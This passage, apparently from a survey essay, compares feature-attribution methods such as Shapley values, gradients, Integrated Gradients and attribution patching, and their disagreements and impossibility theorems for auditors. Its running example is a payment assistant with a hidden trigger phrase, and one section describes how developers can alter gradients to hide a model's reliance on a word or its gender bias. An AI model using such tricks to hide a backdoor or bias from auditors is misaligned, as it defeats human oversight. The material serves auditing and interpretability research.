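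The agreement in case 2 hides a drawback of using the diagonal for yes-or-no features: the scores can depend on how the model treats inputs that cannot occur. A small neural network could implement the payment rule by computing 2A + P + N − 1 and limiting the result to the range 0 to 1. It makes the same decision as A + PN − APN on all eight possible requests, so its Shapley values are the same. But along the diagonal its output rises only between α = 1/4 and α = 1/2, where the gradients are (2, 1, 1), so Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The scores change because the two formulas treat impossible inputs, such as a half-authorised payment, differently.

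### Scoring everything at once

The best argument for gradients is that they take little computation. To delete each token of a 2,000-token prompt one at a time, an auditor has to run the model 2,001 times. Gradient times input takes one forward and one backward pass, and Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes 50 of each, however long the prompt is. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even one ordering of the pixels in a Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs. However, the auditor needs the model's weights to run a backward pass, so gradient methods don't work for someone who can only submit inputs and read outputs.

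The saving matters most inside the model, where there are far more parts to test. The usual experiment there is *activation patching*, a form of ablation with a borrowed replacement value. The tester runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and copies one component's value from the second run into the first. The effect on the output is

Δ = f(a + δ) − f(a)

where a is the component's original value and δ is the change. *Attribution patching*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described in 2023, replaces the experiment with an estimate, the gradient at a times δ. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so the tester can screen a whole network and then run the real experiment on those with the highest estimates.

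### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds over the whole change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the next term in the Taylor expansion. For a single number, that term is ½δ²f″(a), where a is the starting value, δ is the change, and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Doubling the change therefore roughly quadruples the error.

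One study compared gradient-based estimates with real activation patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated words ranked seventh by true effect, but its estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th, so a tester who followed up only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

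Saturation inside attention heads is one known cause of the error. An attention head divides a fixed total weight among the words it reads from. If one word already has nearly all the weight, small changes hardly alter the division, though a large change might. To address this, *AtP** (2024) recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang find that most of the error comes from how later layers respond. When they corrected only for the component's own curvature, the error exceeded 750%.

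Their own correction adds the second-order term for the whole network, which takes one more backward pass per component, and can split the change into several steps. With five steps, the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20% to 3.5% on a name-completion task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual questions. Taking several steps is important when the output is flat at the starting point. In the saturation example, the slope at x = 2 and its rate of change are both zero, so a one-step correction still predicts that setting x to zero has no effect. The five-step correction predicts a fall of 0.8, and the true fall is 1.

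Second derivatives can also reveal overdetermination. In case 2, the second derivative of the payment formula is −1 for A with P and for A with N, and 0 for P with N. The first two pairs are the only ones whose joint removal reverses the approval. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and Zhang and Wang don't compute second derivatives for pairs of components.

Other tests of attribution patching have given mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found the method useful for locating the parts of a model that perform a task, although its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between its estimates and the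 results of activation patching was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the experimenters altered directions in the instructions, the estimated effect was large and positive, but the true effect was negative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026) still described whether the approximation is adequate as an open problem.

Testing the components with the highest estimates in real experiments removes false alarms, but it misses any component that the screening ranked too low. Zhang and Wang therefore compute a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the estimate. In one model, 40% of all components scored above 0.3 and were flagged. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, and about a third of the flagged components had errors that large.

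### The choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, the method assigns zero attribution to a black cat's black pixels, even when the classifier recognises the cat by its colour.

Shapley values and ablation also depend on a baseline, and Sundararajan and Najmi consider it useful to be able to choose one. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to features the applicant can change.

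They also argue that the straight path stays closer to realistic inputs than Shapley values do. The points on the path from a black image to a photograph are dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas a Shapley calculation uses images in which some of the photograph's pixels are replaced with black. This argument is weaker for text, because the usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros, and the points between it and a word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word.

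### Maps that survive random weights

Researchers often display gradient scores for an image as a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels with high scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether these maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could only memorise.

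Maps of the plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. With gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the input, which contains the outline. But the signs of the scores changed, and when the comparison took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

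Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well, since they never resemble each other. They also explained why a good map should stay partly the same when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, the later layers can't respond to it either, whether their weights are random or not, so the lake should have a low score in both cases. In their tests, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect of covering parts of the image better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did.

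All sides in this debate accept that an explanation of a model should depend on its weights. Researchers have since tested other tools on models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. A common automatic measure of how well the labels fit gave similar results for trained and random models.

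### Gradients that a developer can alter

A more serious objection for auditors is that a developer can change a model's gradients while barely changing its decisions. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to an output changes the output by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) manipulated the gradients of text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. They trained a small second network to give every answer about the same score, but with steep gradients on a chosen word, and merged it into the classifier. On film reviews, the merged model agreed with the original about whether a review was positive 99% of the time, but the share of reviews in which the first word had the highest gradient score rose from 8% to 99.5%. The same method hid the gender bias of a model that sorted biographies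 into surgeons and physicians.

Integrated Gradients was much more resistant. It ranked the first word highest in 2.2% of reviews before the merger and 2.8% after. With a single feature, steep slopes in opposite directions cancel, because adding up the slopes along the path gives the change in output. With several features, this protects only the total attribution, and a determined developer can still shift credit between features. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, that share rose to 48%.

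An auditor with access to the weights might notice the second network, although Wang and colleagues suggest ways to disguise it. Deleting the highly scored words and rerunning the model is a more dependable check. The second network barely affects the predictions, so they should change little when a word that only it responds to is deleted.

### Attention weights and recent work on language models

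Attention weights take even less extra computation, because a language model computes them anyway. They show how much each attention head draws on each earlier token, and people often read them as importance scores. But a high weight doesn't show what information the head copied from that token, or whether later layers used it. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which very different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions. In the experiments of *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a model's whole internal state at one point kept 90% of its effect even when the experimenters held the attention weights fixed, so looking only at those weights would have missed most of the effect.

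In practice, however, attention scores are not always less faithful to a model's behaviour than gradient scores. *ICE* (2026) tested both on seven language models in six languages. Gradient scores were more faithful for one model in French (73% against 60%), while attention scores were slightly more faithful for another in German (83% against 80%). The results also depended on how the testers removed tokens.

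Gradient methods remain standard points of comparison for language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with gradient times input and with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several baselines. Newer methods adapt gradients to models that generate one token at a time. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), combines gradients with attention weights for each generated token, then pools the results over the whole answer. The same paper identifies a flaw in a common way of grading such methods, in which a token's score sets the probability of keeping it in the prompt. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the prompt and therefore gets a better grade, even if it ranks the tokens no better.

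*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Scores count as faithful only if they predict the effects of a specified set of edits within a stated tolerance, and only if the model's training included edits of that kind. The paper concludes that gradient methods don't meet it, because people edit prompts by deleting or replacing whole words, and a gradient describes the effect of a much smaller change.

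## Where the four definitions disagree

The definitions differ in more than the size of the change. The table shows the results for the payment assistant, which approves a request if it has an authorisation (A) or contains both the trigger phrase (P) and the company name (N). Each cell gives the results for A, P and N, in that order. In the but-for row, 1 means changing the feature alone would change the decision. Shapley values, ablation and Integrated Gradients use the empty request as the baseline.

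| Measure | Case 1: (0,1,1), approve | Case 2: (1,1,1), approve | Case 3: (0,0,0), refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single ablation | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 |

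In case 1, every row credits P and N, and the rows differ only in whether the two share the credit or each get full credit. In case 2, half of the rows credit no feature and the other half credit all three. In case 3, the but-for test and the gradient single out the missing authorisation, and only the degree of responsibility reflects that the trigger would also have changed the decision. All of these figures are correct, so the differences come from the definitions.

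### Why the scores differ

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between methods that remove features to two choices: how to treat interactions and what to put in place of a missing feature. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the features' separate effects don't account for.

Under the payment rule, A + PN − APN, A's score depends on how a definition counts interactions. In case 2 the three terms are 1, 1 and −1. Adding A to an empty request leaves out the last term, so A scores 1. Removing A from the full request counts that term completely, so A scores 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value counts a third of it, so A scores 2/3. Overdetermination makes this interaction negative, because the authorisation and the trigger are each enough and together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects.

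A two-part trigger is a positive interaction. In case 1, neither P nor N has an effect alone, so P scores 0 when added to an empty request, 1 when removed from the full one, and 1/2 as a Shapley value. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two such measures fill in missing features in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interaction terms, so the measures agree when the features don't interact.

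Correlated features cause disagreement even when they don't interact. In another example from Herbinger and colleagues, the output is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ and x₃ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and x₄ is x₃ plus random noise. Suppose we add x₄ = 1 to an input whose other features are unknown. x₄ scores 2 if we draw the other features from the whole population, but about 2.76 if we draw them only from inputs where x₄ is 1, because a high x₄ suggests that x₃ is 1 rather than −1.

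Herbinger and colleagues reconcile the methods by dividing the inputs into regions. Where x₂ is always 1, for example, the first term is 3x₁ and the interaction disappears. They tested this on models that predict hourly bike rentals. A single split reduced the disagreement to between 21% and 42% of its original level, depending on the model and the methods compared, and three levels of splits reduced it to between 2% and 16%.

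The payment rule also has a region like this. Among unauthorised requests that contain the company name, the phrase alone decides the outcome, and the methods agree about it. But the program chooses its splits from sample data, and only one in 2,000 requests in the realistic mix used earlier falls in that region. Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 inputs for the bike rentals, and a sample of that size would more likely than not contain none of these requests.

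The definitions disagree in case 3 because they use different baselines. Shapley values, ablation and Integrated Gradients compare the empty request with itself and find no difference to explain, whereas the but-for test compares it with a request that has an authorisation. Similar choices can also make a single method give different results. Researchers often test an image classifier by covering one patch of the image at a time with a grey square. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that changing the size of the square can shift the high scores to different parts of the image.

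Plain gradients add another source of disagreement, because they measure a slope rather than the effect of removing an input. Take the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the point (1,5). The gradients are 2 and 1, so x₁ ranks first. Gradient times input gives 2 and 5, so x₂ ranks first. The features don't interact, and the rankings would be the same whether or not they were correlated. Both rankings are correct, since a small increase in x₁ has twice the effect of the same increase in x₂, while x₂ contributes more than half of the output.

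### From one decision to an average

Researchers often average the scores from many decisions to describe a whole model. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) show that a feature's rank can depend heavily on how the scores are summarized. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and computed SHAP scores for everyone in the training data. Capital losses ranked eighth by the average size of their scores, but second by the gap between their highest and lowest scores, because a few people had very large losses. Capital gains ranked third by average size, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people.

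An auditor looking for a rare trigger would do better to rank inputs by the range of their scores than by their average. With the empty baseline, the phrase scores 1/2 in an unauthorised request that contains the trigger, so one such request in the data is enough to give it a wide range. Its average would still be close to zero. Neither ranking would help if the trigger never appeared in the data, because the phrase would score zero every time.

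### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

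The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one using a rank correlation and the other using the share of pairs that both put in the same order. If one explanation ranks income first, debt second and age third, and another swaps income and debt, their feature agreement is 1, their rank agreement is 1/3, and they order two of the three pairs alike.

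Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Four were gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. The others were KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on variations of the input. They applied them to models trained on four datasets:

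- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants;
- German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants;
- a collection of news sentences labelled by topic;
- ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

The methods disagreed more on text than on the COMPAS and German Credit data. Among the top 11 words in each sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings. The results for photographs depended on the size of the features. Rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of an image, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

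On COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs strongly disagreed. The linear example above shows the same pattern, because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. We should therefore expect at least some disagreement from the definitions alone, even if every method worked perfectly.

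Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so different methods may produce different false explanations. Interactions between inputs may be another reason, since complex models can contain more of them and even exact methods treat them differently. Random sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until the scores settled or used far more than earlier work had recommended.

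In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. In 33% of cases, their reason was that one method was inherently better, for instance because its theory was sounder or its paper was newer. In 32%, it was that one explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is particularly risky for auditors, because they are looking for unexpected behaviour.

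The paper also reports that 86% of responses about everyday work described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no answer, and two used a further measure, such as how faithfully each explanation matched the model.

### Flipping decisions without the top-ranked features

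In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) checked LIME and SHAP rankings by testing whether the top features could change the decision. They used the same census data (8 features) and German credit data (20 features), plus data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub (8 features). For 200 inputs from each dataset, two programs searched for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different decision.

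To measure a feature's necessity, they let the programs change only that feature and recorded the success rate, which is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the programs found. To measure sufficiency, they held the feature fixed and let all the others vary. The sufficiency score is the success rate when every feature can vary minus the success rate when this one is fixed. If fixing a feature lowers the success rate from 100% to 85%, its sufficiency is 15%.

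In the German credit data, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced a counterfactual almost every time. In both the German and census data, holding a top-ranked feature fixed hardly affected the success rate. The main exception was the grade that LendingClub gives each loan. Changing the grade alone was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual when LIME ranked it first, but even its sufficiency stayed below 20% with one of the programs.

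Mothilal and colleagues give an example of how a low-ranked feature can flip a decision. A model outputs yes if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1. x₁ contributes far more than x₂ to the total of 0.55, but that total is only 0.05 above the threshold, so reducing x₂ to 0.49 changes the output. A feature's score measures the size of its contribution, but whether changing the feature flips the decision also depends on how close the total is to the threshold.

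The comparison does favour the lower-ranked features. In the German credit data, it compares one feature at a time with the 17 outside the top three. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per input, and a yes-or-no feature has only one other value. Letting the programs change all of the top three together raised necessity, although it stayed below 100% when the researchers asked for more than one counterfactual. The results still show that someone who wants to reverse a decision can't assume they need to change the top-ranked features.

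Mothilal and colleagues also ranked features by how often each one changed in the counterfactuals. In the German credit data, one program most often changed the number of loans a person already had at the bank and their number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. But the two counterfactual programs also gave different results from each other, and one of them was designed to produce varied counterfactuals, which spreads the changes over more features. A high count is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on a feature.

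### When Shapley values and counterfactuals coincide

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that counting changes and computing Shapley values give identical scores under four conditions:

- the Shapley calculation uses the counterfactuals as its baseline;
- it uses the model's yes-or-no decision, not its underlying score;
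- a counterfactual that changes c features gives each of them 1/c of the credit, instead of a full point;
- no counterfactual contains a superfluous change, so undoing any one or more of its changes restores the original decision.

The payment assistant shows why the last condition matters. In case 2, the request (0,0,1) is a counterfactual that removes the authorisation and the phrase. Restoring either one brings back the approval. In the Shapley calculation, the feature restored first gets all the credit, so each scores 1/2. Counting changes gives the same scores. The empty request is also a counterfactual, but it removes the company name unnecessarily. For this counterfactual, counting changes gives each feature 1/3, while the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

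Superfluous changes can even give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In an example from Albini and colleagues, the counterfactual changes five features, one of which never affects the decision. Counting the changes gives all five the same score, but the unused feature has a Shapley value of 0.

Albini and colleagues measured how demanding the conditions are by comparing rankings before and after imposing them, on 1,000 examples from three financial and census datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. Dividing the credit by c changed the rankings little (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), and using yes-or-no decisions changed them modestly (at least 0.89). Removing superfluous changes lowered the correlation to between 0.43 and 0.84 for Shapley values, and between 0.03 and 0.77 for counts of changes.

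Undoing unnecessary changes meets the last condition, but the resulting input may be less realistic. The condition also removes much of what distinguishes Shapley values from simple counting, because every changed feature in a given counterfactual then gets the same score. The theorem shows what the two approaches have in common, but it doesn't mean that ordinary SHAP scores identify what would flip a decision.

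### What the disagreement means

Some researchers do not consider disagreement between methods a flaw. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear one, but over different sets of nearby inputs. The plain gradient uses inputs very close to the original, Integrated Gradients uses inputs on the line from the baseline, and KernelSHAP uses inputs with some features removed. Unless the model is linear, an explanation that is accurate on one set of inputs must be inaccurate on some other set. An explanation can therefore be best only for a specified set of inputs. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion about the assumptions behind each method.

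*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats disagreement between them as a source of insight into the model. Okeson and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They showed seven developers several rankings of the same features, and five of the developers investigated where the rankings differed. One noticed that the rankings differed on capital gains and traced this to outliers in the data.

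Other researchers think this view is too lenient toward the methods. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, point out that feature-scoring methods all claim to show which features are important. But their definitions of importance have diverged, so they can't all capture the same idea. By contrast, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions of what a machine can compute and proved them equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea. Bordt and colleagues think counterfactual explanations are in a better position, because anyone can understand the question they answer, which is what would need to change to get a different prediction.

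Marques-Silva and Huang's objections to Shapley values, and those of Kumar and colleagues, also support this side. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that an explanation of one decision gives no information about a complex model's decision rule unless we assume that the rule is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs.

The first group is right about the definitions. The mean and the median of a set of incomes often differ, as Bordt and colleagues note, without either being incorrect. But people know what a mean and a median are, whereas many users of importance scores don't know what the scores compare.

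The claim that users have one question in mind is less convincing. After an incident like case 2, the owner of the payment assistant might reasonably ask whether blocking the phrase would have stopped the payment. It would not have, so the phrase's Shapley value of 1/6 is misleading as an answer to that question. The owner might also reasonably ask whether the request contained anything besides the authorisation that was enough to get it approved. It did, so the zeros from the but-for test are misleading here. The second question matters more if the owner wants to know whether the assistant has a trigger.

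Agreement between methods can be misleading too. Three of the developers in Okeson and colleagues' study looked for features that ranked highly in every list, which made them more confident that those features mattered. That is reasonable, but agreement on a low score doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. For a routine authorised payment, (1,0,0), all six measures in the table give the authorisation 1 and both parts of the trigger 0.

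## Whether importance scores can reveal an unknown dependence

Those scores contain no sign of the trigger. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients isn't guaranteed to point to the right features often enough to help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. Someone who uses these methods' scores to infer how a model would respond to a change may do no better than guessing.

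### The question as a statistical test

Suppose an auditor wants to know how a lending model's output responds when an applicant's income changes by up to δ and everything else stays the same. The null hypothesis might be that the output doesn't change, and the alternative that it rises with income. The auditor chooses between them by applying a rule to the importance scores, such as "reject the null hypothesis if income's score is above 0.1". The rule may involve chance, so in general it turns the scores into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

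The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each probability over all models that fit the corresponding hypothesis. A perfect rule would have a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A rule that ignores the scores and rejects the null 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

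The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the actual output and the average output over the baseline. This is the efficiency axiom of Shapley values.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get in a model made of its own function alone.

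It also needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously and the baseline sometimes takes values more than δ away from the feature's actual value. If the baseline is the training data, a single example outside that range is enough. The second is that the auditor can't rule out in advance models that behave as either hypothesis requires near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

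Under these conditions, every rule based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 therefore has a specificity of at most 0.1. The auditor could get the same trade-off by ignoring the scores and rejecting the null hypothesis 90% of the time.

### Same score, different behaviour

A model with one feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value be 1. Completeness then allows only one score, f(1) − f(0). All three of these models get a score of 1:

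| Model | What happens if x rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|
| Output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1 | No change |
| Output equals x | Output rises |
| Output rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls at the same rate | Output falls |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, they can construct a model that has both. They adjust the model's outputs at points farther from the input until the baseline average gives the chosen score. If there are several features, linearity lets them do this for one feature while the others contribute nothing.

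To prove the bound, suppose one model fits the null hypothesis, another fits the alternative, and both have identical scores. Any rule based only on the scores rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p.

Completeness and linearity are compatible, and SHAP satisfies both, but satisfying both doesn't let us infer the model's behaviour from the scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, though it uses "complete" in a different sense. Importance scores are often unstable in practice too. In *Signal or noise?*, researchers retrained models that classify heart recordings, using the same data but different random seeds. The models all performed well, but the correlation between their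 importance maps averaged only 0.52.

People make the inference that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone couldn't justify this conclusion, but the conclusion could still be correct.

Because the bound concerns the worst case, scores could still be right about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore studied a family of simple curves. One such curve is f(x) = ax² − x, scored at x = 1 against a baseline that is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8. If a = 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the baseline average is 0.64, so x scores −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising x would raise the output. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction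 for about 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the error rate for curves of this kind is always above 25%.

### Tests on eight datasets

Importance scores might work better on neural networks trained on real data than on models built for a proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, and three were standard collections of small images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

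They then checked whether the scores could predict the results. In one task, they tried to predict from the sign and size of a feature's score whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher output. In the other, they tried to predict from the size of the score whether the output was unusually responsive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all the experiments. For Integrated Gradients, an all-zero baseline generally did worse than one that set every feature to its minimum, but both were often near chance. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

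The tasks suit gradients because they concern small changes near the input. The poor results on images are also weaker evidence against the methods than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel and the researchers sampled ten pixels per test. An auditor would want to know about a whole object or watermark, and a method could rank pixels badly but still highlight the right region. Still, the experiments show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at these tasks on ordinary trained networks.

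### Asking the model directly

An auditor who can run the model can answer the same question without scores. Suppose the model's output is 0 for a given input. The auditor wants to know whether the output stays at 0 as one feature rises by up to δ, or reaches at least ε at some point in that range. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the simplest approach, which is to try n random values in the range and report a dependence if any output is above 0.

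The guarantee requires a limit L on the model's steepness, so that changing the feature by 1 changes the output by at most L. If the output reaches ε at some value, it must then stay above 0 for a distance of ε/L on each side. A random value lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ). The method never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1, and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For example, let L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001. Each query then has a 4% chance of finding the effect, and 57 queries have about a 90% chance. This assumes that the stretch lies entirely inside the range. If the output is highest at the end of the range, half of the stretch falls outside, so each query has a 2% chance and the auditor needs 114 queries to reach the same 90%.

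Queries work because they measure the behaviour in question, while a complete score also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline. Their advantage doesn't come from the limit on steepness, since the impossibility theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

The number of queries needed rises quickly when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might contain a watermark. The auditor changes each pixel by up to 5% and looks for a 1% change in the output, again with L = 1. For one pixel, each query has a 0.4 chance of detecting the effect, so five queries are enough for 90% sensitivity. For ten pixels, the chance falls to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and the auditor needs roughly 20,000 queries. Each further pixel multiplies the number by 2.5, so 20 pixels would take about 200 million. If the effect is strongest when all the pixels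 are at the ends of their ranges, even ten take about 22 million.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case. The auditor could test the ten pixels separately with about 50 queries, but would miss any effect that requires several to change at once, as the payment assistant's trigger does. That trigger also violates the assumption about steepness, because completing it switches the decision abruptly from refusal to approval.

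Direct queries also require the auditor to choose the features, the range and the size of effect in advance. Scores appeal to auditors because they seem to make those choices unnecessary.

### When scores do carry information

The theorem assumes a rich class of possible models, and an auditor who knows more about the model can learn more from its scores. If the model is linear, for example, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this to nearly linear models. They show that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and its scores don't change much when the model changes slightly, then it gives roughly the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The approximation is better when the model curves less.

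Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make the dependence on prior knowledge precise. They start with all the models in some class that give the observed output for the input, then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models, as a group, are less able to fit random labels than the models they started with. The ability to fit random labels is a standard measure of a class's complexity.

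| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| Interventional SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree up to a fixed depth |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | a function of limited steepness |

The gradient result holds because tiny ripples can change a model's slope while barely changing its output. SHAP uses outputs from a much larger part of the input space, but a deep enough tree can still get the required scores while behaving in almost any way elsewhere. Günther and colleagues therefore want developers who supply explanations for an audit to vouch that either the model is simple or the explanation is stable.

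Their definition is stricter than some audits need, though. A single-feature change that flips the decision, or a nonzero interventional Shapley value, proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere. Either result excludes every model that ignores the feature, even if the remaining models are just as complex as before. The impossibility theorem concerns dependence near the input at hand, which a nonzero Shapley value doesn't establish.

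Dropping the axioms isn't enough by itself to make importance scores reveal what a model depends on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive and build scores from simpler parts, keeping linearity. In one version with two features, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other varies. If a model always outputs 1, both features score 1, although neither affects the output. An auditor would have to compare such scores across different values of a feature to learn whether it affects the output.

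### Combining scores from many inputs

The theorem is about the scores for one input. Many researchers instead average the sizes of SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard features with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that discarding a feature can be a mistake even when it scores exactly 0 on every realistic input.

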